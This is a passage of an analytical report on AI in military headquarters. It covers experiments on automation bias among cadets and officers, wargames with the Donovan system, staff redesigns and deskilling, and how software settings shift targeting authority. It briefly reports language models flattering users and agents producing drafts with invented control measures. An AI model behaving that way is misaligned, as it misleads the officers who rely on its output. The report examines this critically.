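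The gap has other possible explanations. The public's practice score was barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, so this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The cadets also changed their answers less often whoever was advising them, which may reflect confidence or stubbornness as much as good judgement about AI. They took the test three years after the public, when AI tools were far more familiar.

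The 44 per cent figure for aversion looks high, and Kahn and colleagues conclude that people in both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. But their counts cast doubt on whether they analysed only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, as they say they did. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, or 1,180 in all, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 easier rounds should have included it. Random advice on a question with two possible answers should contradict the first answer only half the time, so only about 260 rounds should have qualified, but the analysis covers 516.

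The total therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who correctly said "enemy", heard "enemy" from the AI and kept the answer counts as having rejected good advice, and the true rate of aversion could be much lower than 44 per cent. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from a cadet's confidence in their first answer.

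The cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told it was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in training. Whether the adviser was human or AI made almost no difference. Trusting a tested adviser more was sensible given what the cadets knew, but in the experiment the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so it made them more willing to follow advice that was no better. Officers may respond the same way when a headquarters announces that a program has passed its tests, whether or not those tests covered the task they are using it for.

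About 45 per cent of the cadets the researchers emailed completed the survey, in return for a tiny bonus on a course mark. The design could detect only errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, because it didn't test whether cadets would miss something the AI had failed to mention.

### Decisions to strike and to shoot

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online by the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July, comes closer to the work of a targeting cell. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested the replica's effect on combat decisions in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study is part of a project that compares AI tools with traditional intelligence work, according to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting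 Processes*. The abstract, reproduced on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog (Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially where a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. More detailed information closed the gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical scholars have claimed so often that officers will approve AI targets without scrutiny that the claim risks becoming conventional wisdom without being tested. He also stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

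Neither his essay nor the abstract gives the size of the gap. A reader's comment under Schneier's post, which describes the paper's figures and tables, reports that each proposed strike in the second experiment came with three pieces of source data. It also reports that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. A blog comment is a weak source, but if this one is accurate, the outcome depends on who reviews the target as well as on the adviser.

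The comparison shows that people trusted the machine less than they trusted a human officer, but not whether they trusted it too little. Suppose participants approve 80 per cent of the strikes a human officer recommends and 70 per cent of those the software recommends, when only 60 per cent deserve approval in either case. They are still approving too many of the software's strikes. We would need to know how often the software was right before calling their reluctance a mistake. The law of war also calls for some extra caution about a strike that might kill many civilians, and most commanders would want it.

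The effect of explanations can also be read in two ways. People may assume that a human intelligence officer knows more than he has written down. If so, they have a fair reason to prefer him when neither he nor the software gives any details, and that reason weakens once the software shows its sources. According to the abstract, explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations. But an explanation that raises approval helps only if the target is a good one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people with little background in AI.

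These results are hard to reconcile with the officers' accounts from Gaza, in which approving a name took about 20 seconds. Another commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the participants had behaved differently because researchers were watching, which is possible. The situations also differed. The officers in Gaza said they were working through a list that the army had already approved for wide use, under commanders who demanded more targets. An officer who distrusts software in an experiment might still approve its targets on duty because superiors have decided to rely on it.

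A smaller Australian experiment, described in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, found neither bias nor aversion. In 2024 Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy 12 film clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached. Each trainee played a gunner protecting a patrol, who could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of image-recognition software, which were not always correct, and others carried none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees chose correctly.

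The trainees badly needed help with one set of clips, in which the stranger held either a rifle or a camera. If one reads the published estimates as an ordinary logit model, trainees watching the clearer footage chose correctly about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle and about 29 per cent of the time when it was a camera. Most of them shot the stranger with the camera, and a correct label on the screen had no detectable effect on that error. In the other set of clips they chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time, which left little room for the labels to help.

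The trainees had been told that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues think this may have led some to ignore the labels entirely. They also suggest that people prefer to rely on their own eyes. With 81 participants and four separate analyses, the study could easily have missed a modest effect in either direction.

### What war-college officers say they would trust

Senior officers are harder to recruit for studies than cadets, but they decide which tools a headquarters buys and how it uses them. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether a crisis calls for force (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions that differ in several features at once and the researcher works out how much each feature affected their answers.

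The officers trusted AI more when it had a non-lethal purpose, when it was more precise and when humans kept some control. They also weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the mission's success. Oversight, particularly international oversight, increased their trust, and officers who thought Congress should approve military AI trusted it more. Rank made a limited difference. Lushenko argues that these results contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically.

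The officers made distinctions when they thought about AI in the abstract, but they were judging descriptions of systems, not actual advice that could be right or wrong. An officer may sincerely say that she trusts only precise systems under human control and then, at three in the morning, accept whatever is on the screen. Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and he acknowledges that this expectation may be wrong and amount to over-reliance. He also cites research in which people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, so persuading officers to trust a tool won't necessarily improve their decisions.

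### When the software proposes first

Staff officers mostly plan in groups, and the outcome may depend on who speaks first. Anchoring is the influence of a first number or plan on later judgement, even after people have reason to abandon it. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a case from a wargame at the US Army War College on 18 July 2025. The wargame was part of a course for staff officers and concerned the Army's command in the Pacific.

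One team had Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. Because of what had happened in previous trials, the organisers discouraged the team from using it at first. As soon as they allowed it, still early in the game, the team asked Donovan for a solution. Its plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. About half an hour into the game, the team realised the plan wouldn't work, but one member still defended it, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf judge that the plan stifled the team's own ideas, delayed necessary changes and nearly made the team lose.

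An exercise on 1 July gave a different result. Army officers training as strategists had to write a US policy response to a Chinese cyber-attack. Taiwan wasn't mentioned in the scenario, the officers' papers or Donovan's output. Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI can't draw inferences about problems that have no precedent, which they call abductive reasoning, and that no amount of prompting will change this.

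This conclusion goes well beyond the evidence. A language model's training data contains a great deal about Taiwan, and Donovan could well have mentioned it if someone had asked what else might matter in a dispute with China. The exercise's lead facilitator also said that students had been leaving Taiwan out of their proposals ever since it faded from the news. The software didn't cause the omission, but it failed to correct a habit the students probably brought with them, which is a real weakness in a tool meant to widen a group's thinking. The students also moved away from Donovan's first answer, and their final proposal was far less aggressive than the one it had recommended.

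So the two events point in different directions on anchoring. Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call the evidence "anecdotal and experiential". They don't compare the July 18 team with one that planned the same operation unaided, and many human staffs have become attached to plans they couldn't supply. GPT-4o dates from 2024. A newer model might have identified the missing resources, but it might also have written a plan whose flaws took longer than half an hour to find. Wilcox and Metcalf wrote the article mainly to defend mission command against automated planning, and they use the games as illustrations.

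### Why the results differ

The studies put people in quite different positions, and much of the apparent conflict comes from that.

| Study | Participants | When the advice came | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 US cadets and 702 members of the public | After the person had answered | Cadets followed bad advice about half as often |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | With the proposed strike | More approvals on a human officer's information |
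| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | On screen during the clip | No detectable effect |
| Lushenko | Officers at two US war colleges | No advice, only descriptions of AI | Trust varied with purpose, precision and oversight |
| Wilcox and Metcalf | Groups in two War College events | Early in the work | One team built on a flawed plan, another group moved away from the AI's proposal |

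The cadets had to give their own answer before they heard the advice, and people tend to stand by an answer they have already given. The wargame team asked for the machine's plan before settling on its own, so it had less to defend. The same officer could therefore look averse to AI in Kahn's experiment and biased towards it in the wargame. Nobody has yet tested this explanation by giving the same officers the same advice both before and after they commit to an answer, but it fits these results better than the idea that officers have a fixed level of trust in machines.

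Reliance on AI also depends on what people can check for themselves. A cadet can look at a wing and a gunner can look at a rifle, so neither has to rely on the software. A plan for the Pacific covers ships, fuel and ports in many places, and finding out that it needs more transport than the force owns takes half an hour or more. Most staff products are also hard to check quickly. Experiments with pictures may therefore make officers look less reliant on AI than they would be in a planning cell.

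High stakes seem to make people less willing to rely on AI, at least when participants must approve a strike that could kill civilians. In much of a staff's work, the stakes are less obvious. An officer who would hesitate over a strike near a clinic may accept a fuel estimate or a summary of patrol reports without question, though an error in either could also lead to deaths later.

Time pressure is harder to judge from these studies. Kahn and colleagues allowed only 7 or 10 seconds, but they asked for just ten judgements in all. No participant faced hundreds of proposals at the end of a 12-hour shift, and in practice heavy volume seems to make people check less carefully. A tired reviewer who has stopped reading closely could accept more of the software's suggestions or ignore more of them, depending on which takes less effort. In most headquarters, accepting is probably easier.

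Experience can mean knowing about AI, being good at the task or having used a particular tool for a long time, and some of these may reduce over-reliance while others increase it. Knowing more about AI seemed to reduce it in the survey of 9,000 people, though not in the comparison with the cadets. Officers who are good at the task can compare the advice with their own judgment. But long use of a good tool may increase over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

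Finally, a group can correct an error or entrench it. If each of five planners has a 40 per cent chance of noticing that a plan lacks transport, and they read it separately, the chance that at least one notices is about 92 per cent. If four of them take their view from whoever reads it first, the chance stays at 40 per cent. Software that gives the whole team a finished plan makes it easier for everyone to start with the same assumptions, though a confident colonel who proposes a plan first can have the same effect. Lushenko mentions research in which people come to trust AI by watching how others treat it, and he expects this social pressure to be powerful in armed forces, where leaders influence how others behave. A major who doubts the software's plan may then also have to disagree with a colonel who likes it.

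### From one decision to months in a headquarters

The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, and after practice nobody told them whether the adviser had been right, so they couldn't learn how far to trust it. An officer who uses a tool every day does learn, but from a skewed sample of its mistakes. If the tool clears a track that has a crater in it, a truck gets stuck and the whole division hears about it. But nobody finds out when it wrongly warns her off a good track, because she sends the trucks by a longer route. Over several months, she may come to distrust the tool's clearances and trust its warnings too much, even if it makes both kinds of mistake equally often. An experiment that measures trust with a single score would miss this difference.

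Errors of omission are also difficult to produce in a short test, because the experimenter shows participants a picture or a proposed strike and they know they have to judge it. In a headquarters, an officer first has to notice that there is something to judge. The captain who stopped reading the patrol reports erred by no longer checking what the summary left out, not by misjudging a piece of advice. Experiments that always prompt participants with advice can't measure how often this happens, or whether officers can still spot a gap after a year with the tool.

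Experiments on individuals also fail to capture the effects of rules and blame. Kahn and colleagues note that a headquarters could instruct its staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. They would attribute the resulting errors to the senior officers who wrote the procedure, not to bias in the person at the screen. They suggest studying such cases with teams in a laboratory. Even without a written rule, an officer who wrongly overrides the software has to explain herself, while one who accepts a bad recommendation can point to the tool her commander chose. Dobos and colleagues describe a related idea, moral buffering, in which people hand a hard decision to a machine partly to protect themselves from guilt. Participants in a study don't risk their careers or anyone's life when they make a mistake.

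For these reasons, it would be unwise to apply the cadets' 8 per cent to the thousands of proposals a targeting system can produce in a day. The real rate could be higher because of fatigue and orders from above, or lower because several people look at each target and the worst errors are discovered. The cadets' result is good evidence that young officers don't automatically do what a machine suggests, but much weaker evidence about how a tired staff behaves after relying on the same tool for months.

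Software may change a headquarters even when every officer there trusts it exactly as much as it deserves. Shereshevsky thinks this is the more profound risk. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have often held back partly because they couldn't find or strike more targets. In work with Yuval Shany, he argues that software which finds lawful targets much faster removes that practical limit, so a force may cause far more destruction without breaking the law. He calls this argument theoretical and says it remains an open question whether a state in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software. An experiment that asks one person about one strike can't answer that question, because each approval may be reasonable and the change is in the number of approvals.

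## How do staff jobs and skills change?

A supply officer who used to spend an evening writing a fuel estimate may now spend ten minutes reading one that software wrote. This saves her time, but writing the estimates also taught her what they tend to leave out. Whether the time saved is worth the lost practice depends largely on which parts of the work the software does.

### A task that failed at every stage

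In *Automating the Action Officer*, Canter (2026), a civilian planner at the Pentagon, examines how AI changes staff jobs and skills there. Action officers write papers, make charts, give briefings and get other offices to agree. Canter divides their work into five stages: someone sets a requirement, someone assigns it to an office, an officer there analyses the problem, the officer produces a deliverable such as a briefing, and people carry out the decision (implementation).

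He applies the scheme to a task he was once given, which was to merge separate streams of operational and intelligence reporting into a new decision support tool by a fixed date. The task went wrong at all five stages.

The requirement came in a memo the department's deputy signed days before leaving office. It listed no point of contact, so nobody was left who could explain the task or wanted it done. Software might have flagged the missing name, but Canter thinks a person has to own every task, because other offices stop taking it seriously when nobody does. He sees easy gains only with predictable requirements, such as those set by law, which agencies routinely deliver late and software could start on time.

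The memo then went from office to office, spending days in each, and reached him weeks overdue. Canter is most confident about automating the assignment of work. He argues that a program with access to the organisation charts and regulations would route work faster and more accurately than an officer, and could pass unusual cases to a person.

Canter considers analysis the riskiest stage to automate. The task was new and needed original thought and some scepticism. He wants officers to work out the basic questions themselves before they open an AI tool, partly because relying on models can weaken critical thinking and because their output tends to flatter users, in organisations that already have too many yes-men. An officer who has only pasted in a model's text also can't explain how the staff reached its conclusion. Canter would happily use a model as a devil's advocate, though, and thinks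 the people who wrote the memo would have benefited from one.

The deliverables depended on technical infrastructure that didn't exist, and they required so much reporting from senior executives that it gave them a reason to oppose the idea. Software could have drafted the papers sooner, but it wouldn't have solved either problem. For implementation, the memo set rigorous metrics but created no body to review them. An AI agent could have prompted officers for updates and merged their replies into a status report, but it couldn't have made anyone care about the result.

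Canter concludes that automation would have improved the assignment and the analysis, but that the task would still have failed. Too much automation might have made things worse by making a bad idea look like a well-run project. This is a single example, chosen to make his point, but most people who have worked in a large office will recognise it.

### What staffs have handed over so far

In a 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, three captains from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division describe drawing a similar line during an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Their plans officer stood at a map and talked through a defensive operation for twenty minutes while the intelligence and fire support officers added details and software transcribed the discussion. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a correctly formatted first draft of the brigade's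 order.

Other tools searched the division's order for tasks and deadlines. Within an hour of receiving that order, the brigade sent its battalions a warning order, an early notice that lets them start preparing. The staff finished three full orders in about 23 hours each and still left two-thirds of the available time to the battalions.

The plans officer worked out the courses of action by hand with the commander and the operations officer, without suggestions from the software. The officers used the software to think up awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

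The captains say that all this gave the commander and staff more time to think. If so, the exercise differed from Gaza and Iran, where commanders mostly used the saved time to strike more targets. But the captains are judging their own work, and no second brigade did the same exercise without the tools. The drafts also contained wrong unit names, invented control measures (the lines and points on a map that coordinate units) and travel times off by thirty to sixty minutes. The section chiefs caught these mistakes. If they had missed an error in a travel time, a battalion could have reached the river an hour late and missed its link-up or come under friendly fire.

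Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a more direct comparison at the US Army Command and General Staff College. Fourteen students did a mission analysis by the usual method in about five hours. Two others built a set of AI agents and produced a parallel briefing in two hours, including an hour spent setting up the agents. The AI-assisted work took 4 hours of officers' time, compared with roughly 70 for the usual method.

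The organisers rated the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the human one, or 90 per cent excluding the slides that relied on maps and diagrams, which the agents couldn't draw. An exact match counted as 100 per cent, so the score measures resemblance, and an original idea would have lost points. However, the organisers judged the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students'. The agents also left out risk assessments because of a gap in their instructions, whereas someone in a group of fourteen people would probably have asked about the risks.

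Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that a small number of student officers at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to a language model in four planning exercises during the 2024–25 academic year. The officers could choose when to use it, and they used it most at the start, in mission analysis, and less in later steps. The few who kept using it thought its answers got better.

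Students also used the model more outside their own speciality. One artillery officer was much keener on it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner than when he worked on artillery, where he expected to learn little from it. This was sensible, but it means officers rely on a model most in the subjects where they are least able to notice its mistakes. Students who needed help often just asked each other. Chapa and Cantu see that as a reason to redesign planning teams so that everyone must compare the team's work with the model's at set points.

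### Faster work, but not everywhere

Canter expects automation to let a staff do work in parallel that it used to do in sequence. Suppose the intelligence, operations, supply and engineer sections each need six hours to work on the river-crossing plan. In sequence, they take 24 hours. If all four start at once, with agents passing drafts between them, they could finish in six.

When staff sections plan at the same time, each works from assumptions that the others may be about to change. If four sections are planning a river crossing and the engineers find in the fifth hour that the southern bank won't bear the trucks, the other three have spent five hours on the wrong crossing. If the engineers had gone first, the others wouldn't have started. Less time is lost when AI agents do the planning, since they can redo a plan in minutes, but the officers who check the plan must read it all again.

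Canter's second predicted change is a process that adapts to the problem. Agencies tend to force every question through the same offices. A program given the leadership's priorities could detect when a late answer would do more harm than an incomplete one, and skip some of those offices. He admits that this is politically dangerous and could narrow the range of opinion. He would leave the choice to older, rule-based software, because people write its rules and can trace what it did.

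He also warns that a staff's teams will fall out of step with one another if only some are automated. Uneven automation is likely because classified networks have no connection to the outside and differ from one another in design, so tools reach unclassified offices first.

Suppose the division's intelligence section uses agents that revise the enemy picture every hour, while the supply section needs six hours to produce a fuel plan. By the time the plan is ready, it is six revisions out of date. The supply officers can start again every hour and never finish, or ignore the revisions and hope the plan still works. The chief of staff could release the enemy picture only every six hours, but the division would then lose most of the speed it gained from the agents.

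Some parts of a staff can already work faster than others. A CSIS study quotes an account of a division whose main command post, which handles orders and targets, often outpaced the supply and protection staffs in its smaller posts.

### Three designs for a smaller staff

*Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025) proposes reorganising the headquarters entirely. The numbered staff sections date back to Napoleon's time and have grown with every new kind of warfare. Large headquarters are slow and easy to find. In Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures*, Jensen points to the Russian command posts that Ukraine has destroyed. He argues that smaller teams with AI agents could survive better and ask "what if" in the time staffs now spend on slides.

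The study compares three staff designs. The Networked Staff keeps today's sections but shrinks them and gives each one an AI agent. The intelligence agent sends likely enemy moves straight to the fires agent, which proposes targets and checks munitions stocks, and officers review the output.

The Relational Staff has the fewest people. Each cluster of AI agents plans the whole operation, and one might prepare a defence while another prepares an attack to disrupt the enemy first. An officer called a switcher, probably the commander, starts the clusters and chooses between their plans. The arrangement depends heavily on that one person's ability to ask the right questions.

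In the Adaptive Staff, a small group of officers works with a planning agent. Other agents keep testing the plan against supplies, readiness and the enemy's movements, and send back the results, so the plan is never final.

The study did not test any of these designs with a working staff. The researchers loaded over 200 texts on doctrine, staff history and sociology into Scale AI's Donovan and had ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini sketch the designs and list their weaknesses. The same three models then scored how well each design would perform against three campaigns from Chinese doctrine. Experienced officers discussed the output in three workshops of about ten people each.

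| Average score | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Missile and air strikes | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |

Jensen and Strohmeyer write in their summary that the Adaptive Staff scored highest in every scenario, but the Relational Staff scored higher in the landing scenario. They also report an average of 4.39 for the Adaptive Staff, although its three scores average 4.23. The Adaptive Staff still ranks first overall, ahead of the Relational Staff at 3.90.

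The bigger weakness is that the study's 90 scores for each design came from three models answering the same prompts repeatedly. The study reports that the differences between designs are statistically significant, but they show only that the models consistently favored one description, which they had helped write. The models also never scored a present-day staff alongside the three designs, so the scores can't support the study's claim that small staffs produced more viable options, faster, than large ones.

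Jensen and Strohmeyer call their results "only illustrative" and mainly recommend several years of wargames that test the designs against each other. They disclose that the Pentagon's chief AI office funded the work and that Scale AI employs Strohmeyer. Even though it sells the software, Scale AI has written that experiments so far have produced too little comparative evidence to guide adoption across the force.

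The study's conditions are demanding. The armed forces would need much more computing power on classified networks, defences against an enemy who jams the links or feeds the agents false data, and records of how each agent reached its advice. They would also need officers who can audit that advice and take over when the network fails. The staff would be smaller than today's, and more would be expected of each member. Switchers would be so few and so highly trained that Jensen and Strohmeyer expect China to single them out, possibly for blackmail or assassination before a war.

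### Is it too early to reorganise?

Wilcox and Metcalf, the War College authors whose team built on a machine's flawed plan, have a technical objection to designing a new kind of staff around AI agents. In tests with staff officers at Northern Command, the headquarters for the defence of North America, the language model couldn't calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember anything beyond the text it could hold at one time. Agents string many steps together without supervision, so Wilcox and Metcalf consider models with these faults a poor foundation for them. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found similar faults in Donovan and added that the way the Army buys software makes them hard to fix.

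These objections are already becoming outdated. The War College's July 2025 wargame used GPT-4o, and newer models calculate far better and can process much more text at once. An agent with access to route-planning software also doesn't need to calculate driving times itself. Still, the brigade at Fort Polk reported in 2026 that it was finding travel times wrong by up to an hour, and the staff college's agents, which ran on models of the GPT-4.1 generation, couldn't produce a map. To check fairly whether these objections still hold, the War College would need to repeat its tests with current models that have access to proper mapping tools.

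The other objection would apply even with better models. Wilcox and Metcalf say that good staff officers take ownership of a problem. They care whether the plan works because they have to brief it themselves and know that soldiers will live with the results. If using AI starts to erode the staff's understanding of the plan, the officers should work without it until they have caught up. Staff officers probably don't all feel this way about routine work such as a road movement annex, but a commander still needs someone at the briefing who can answer hard questions.

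### How a staff loses a skill

Suppose a captain in the division's supply section writes fuel estimates by hand. Her first estimate is too low because she counted the miles to the river but not the hours trucks spend idling in line for the bridge. The major asks her why, and she never makes that mistake again. Then the division installs an AI agent that writes the estimates. She checks its estimates well because she knows to look for idling time, and the section's results improve.

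Two years later she moves to another post. Her successor has read hundreds of the agent's estimates but has never written one himself. When the agent leaves out the idling time, the figure looks normal to him. He eventually becomes the major who supervises the section, and he doesn't know what to ask about the estimates.

A staff section can quickly lose its experience of doing the work by hand, even if no one forgets anything, because officers change jobs so often. Suppose a section has twelve officers who have all done the work by hand, and each year four of them are replaced by officers who haven't. Eight of the original twelve remain after one year, four after two and none after three. A trial in the first year would show experienced officers catching the agent's errors, but it would be a poor guide to the fourth year, when none of those officers would be left.

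The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the general problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper about industrial control rooms. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they couldn't automate, which is usually watching for faults and taking over when the machine fails. But people are bad at watching a process in which little happens. Operators also get less practice, so their skills fade, even though taking over requires more skill than routine operation because something has already gone wrong.

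Bainbridge noticed that operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has only been monitoring lacks that feel, however skilled they are. The same is true of a staff. After five hours of mission analysis, fourteen students at the staff college knew the mission well. Two people used AI agents to produce the other briefing in two hours, one of which they spent building software. If the agents had failed at that point, only those two people would have been there to continue the work.

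She also pointed out that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had learned in manual plants. She thought the most successful systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators would rarely have to act.

In war this can be deadly, as two accidents with the Patriot air-defence missile show. In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both of its crew. The system had misclassified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Ten days later another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It judged that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado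 as its flight path changed if the Patriot crew had waited.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the Patriot missile for the US Army for more than 35 years, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated much of the engagement without thinking through what the crews would then have to do. The crews now supervised an automatic process, which takes more expertise than operating a weapon step by step, but they trained mostly on routine drills. Hawley concluded that if a crew can't judge when the system is wrong, the system is fully automatic in practice, even if the manual calls for human control.

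The Patriot crews lacked a skill mainly because they had never learned it, rather than because it had faded. They also had to decide within moments, whereas a planning staff usually has hours, and the Patriot of 2003 didn't use the kind of AI that staffs use now. The losses are good evidence that supervising automation is a skill in its own right, but much weaker evidence of how fast a planner's judgement fades.

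The recent exercises don't settle that either. The paper on the staff-college trial calls skill loss a legitimate worry, but argues that careful use of AI could sharpen officers' skills by sparing them rote work. Neither the brigade nor the two staff colleges report taking the tools away afterwards to see what their officers could still do. The brigade's section chiefs did catch errors, as Bainbridge would have expected of a first generation that learned to plan before it had AI.

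Medicine has a measurement of this kind, though it is only an analogy for staff work. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights growths in the bowel, and examines only procedures done without it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent in the three months after. The doctors were experienced, but a few months of exposure to AI apparently weakened their ability to find adenomas without it.

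The colonoscopy study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Spotting a growth on a screen is also a narrow visual skill that a doctor uses many times a week, while an officer may plan only a few large operations in a career. The study doesn't show whether planning skills are more fragile, because officers have so little practice to lose, or less fragile, because planning relies on broader knowledge.

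AI might also help officers learn. At a staff-college wargame in November 2025, it led novice planners to apply doctrine more deeply, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). A captain could use an agent to practise ten fuel estimates in an afternoon and find out immediately what she had missed. Some skills, such as aligning text boxes, aren't worth preserving. The skills worth protecting are those needed to check the software or do its work when it fails.

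Canter cites research in which the gains from AI go mainly to people with less skill and experience. A commander who wants quick results therefore has a reason to give the tools to the most junior officers first, but those officers still have to learn the work.

### Checkers, go-betweens and data officers

Some of the people freed by automation will have to do jobs that didn't exist before. Canter wants dedicated quality-assurance staff to judge whether changes proposed by an AI tool make sense in context. He also wants specialists who can explain the tools to ordinary officers and the officers' needs to engineers. Jensen and Strohmeyer propose a fast-track qualification for mid-ranking officers to become "AI facilitators". Chapa and Cantu watched enthusiastic students give up because they couldn't get anything useful out of an AI tool, so they propose training a small share of each team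 to coach the rest.

The captains at Fort Polk propose the most specific rules. Each type of product, such as a timeline or an order, should have a named person who validates it, and the staff should keep one authoritative copy of every document, with a record of versions. The captains think a brigade that adopts AI without these rules is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it.

Keeping that authoritative copy and writing the agents' instructions are both jobs for a data officer, even if nobody uses the title. At the staff college, risk assessments were missing from the briefing because of a gap in those instructions. In an ordinary staff, the chief of staff would look after such a checklist, and a headquarters would be unwise to leave it to a junior officer just because they are good with computers.

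Both the new jobs and the amount of text the tools write reduce the saving in staff. Another exercise account in Small Wars Journal reports that intelligence and executive summaries, which had rarely exceeded three pages, averaged 20 once the staff used a model. If seven sections each send one summary to a chief of staff who reads a page in two minutes, the reading time rises from 42 minutes to 4 hours and 40 minutes. The longer summaries covered more, including complex civil issues, but the chief of staff will probably ask an AI assistant to shorten them.

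Good checkers are also hard to produce, because the best ones have done the work themselves. Armies have long trained them by having captains write estimates and majors correct them. For the next few years, plenty of officers will have learned that way. After that, a headquarters that needs good checkers will have to let captains write some estimates themselves, even when a fuel estimate takes an evening and the software could write it in a minute.

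## Do authority and responsibility move within the chain of command?

A captain who writes a fuel estimate has no authority to choose where the division crosses the river. But if she reports that the southern route needs more fuel than the division has, the commander will almost certainly choose the northern one. Formal authority is the right to give orders, and practical influence is the effect a person has on what those orders contain. Staff officers have always had considerable practical influence. Alberts and Hayes's idea of decision rights covers both authority and influence.

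When software writes the staff estimate, nobody's formal authority changes, but some of the influence of the captain who would otherwise have written it passes to whoever configured the software. That person may work for a contractor and may never have met the commander.

### Settings that decide

Suppose the division's software lists the weapons that could hit a new target, and an officer picks one. A technician has set the list to show the fastest weapon first. In one week, the officers handle 200 targets and, because they are busy, take the top suggestion for 160. In 50 of those cases, a slower weapon would have put fewer civilians at risk, and it would have come first if the technician had ranked the list by expected harm. His choice of ranking changed the weapon used in 50 strikes, but he approved none of them, and the record of each strike shows only the officer's name.

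A technician's choice of what the software puts first may be proper. If the commander told the technician to prioritize speed, the software will apply that priority more consistently than tired officers would. The problem arises when the commander doesn't know that anyone made a choice. A threshold, such as the confidence level that commanders reportedly accepted in Gaza, has an even greater effect because it determines which names reach an analyst at all. Sometimes nobody chose the priorities, because a model that learned its ranking from last year's approvals will repeat the habits of officers who have since left.

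Defaults have a similar effect. Wilcox and Metcalf open their article with a fictional lieutenant colonel on duty in an American command post in Europe. One AI system urges her to fire on a drone swarm over the Baltics. Another drafts the strike orders, reassigns air defences and fills in a notice to NATO allies without being asked. A timer gives her 60 seconds to either accept with one click or work out another response. The scenario is not evidence about real systems, but it shows how much an officer's decision can depend on whoever set the timer and chose what the software would prepare in advance.

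Senior officers can also influence decisions they never see. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) discusses press reports in which an Israeli source said that superiors judged the targeting staff by how many targets it produced. Such a measure affects every approval. The paper calls the resulting lack of time "induced" because it came from the hierarchy. In a nuclear alert, by contrast, time is short because a missile may land within 30 minutes.

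The person who decides may not be the one named in the formal rules. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) reports that Israeli protocol requires a high-ranking officer to approve a fixed target, and the chief of staff or his deputy to approve an individual as a target. This is hard to reconcile with the intelligence officers' accounts of approving men from the Lavender list in about 20 seconds each. The chief of staff may have delegated his power to approve, or the rule may have covered only senior figures.

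### Will command move up or down?

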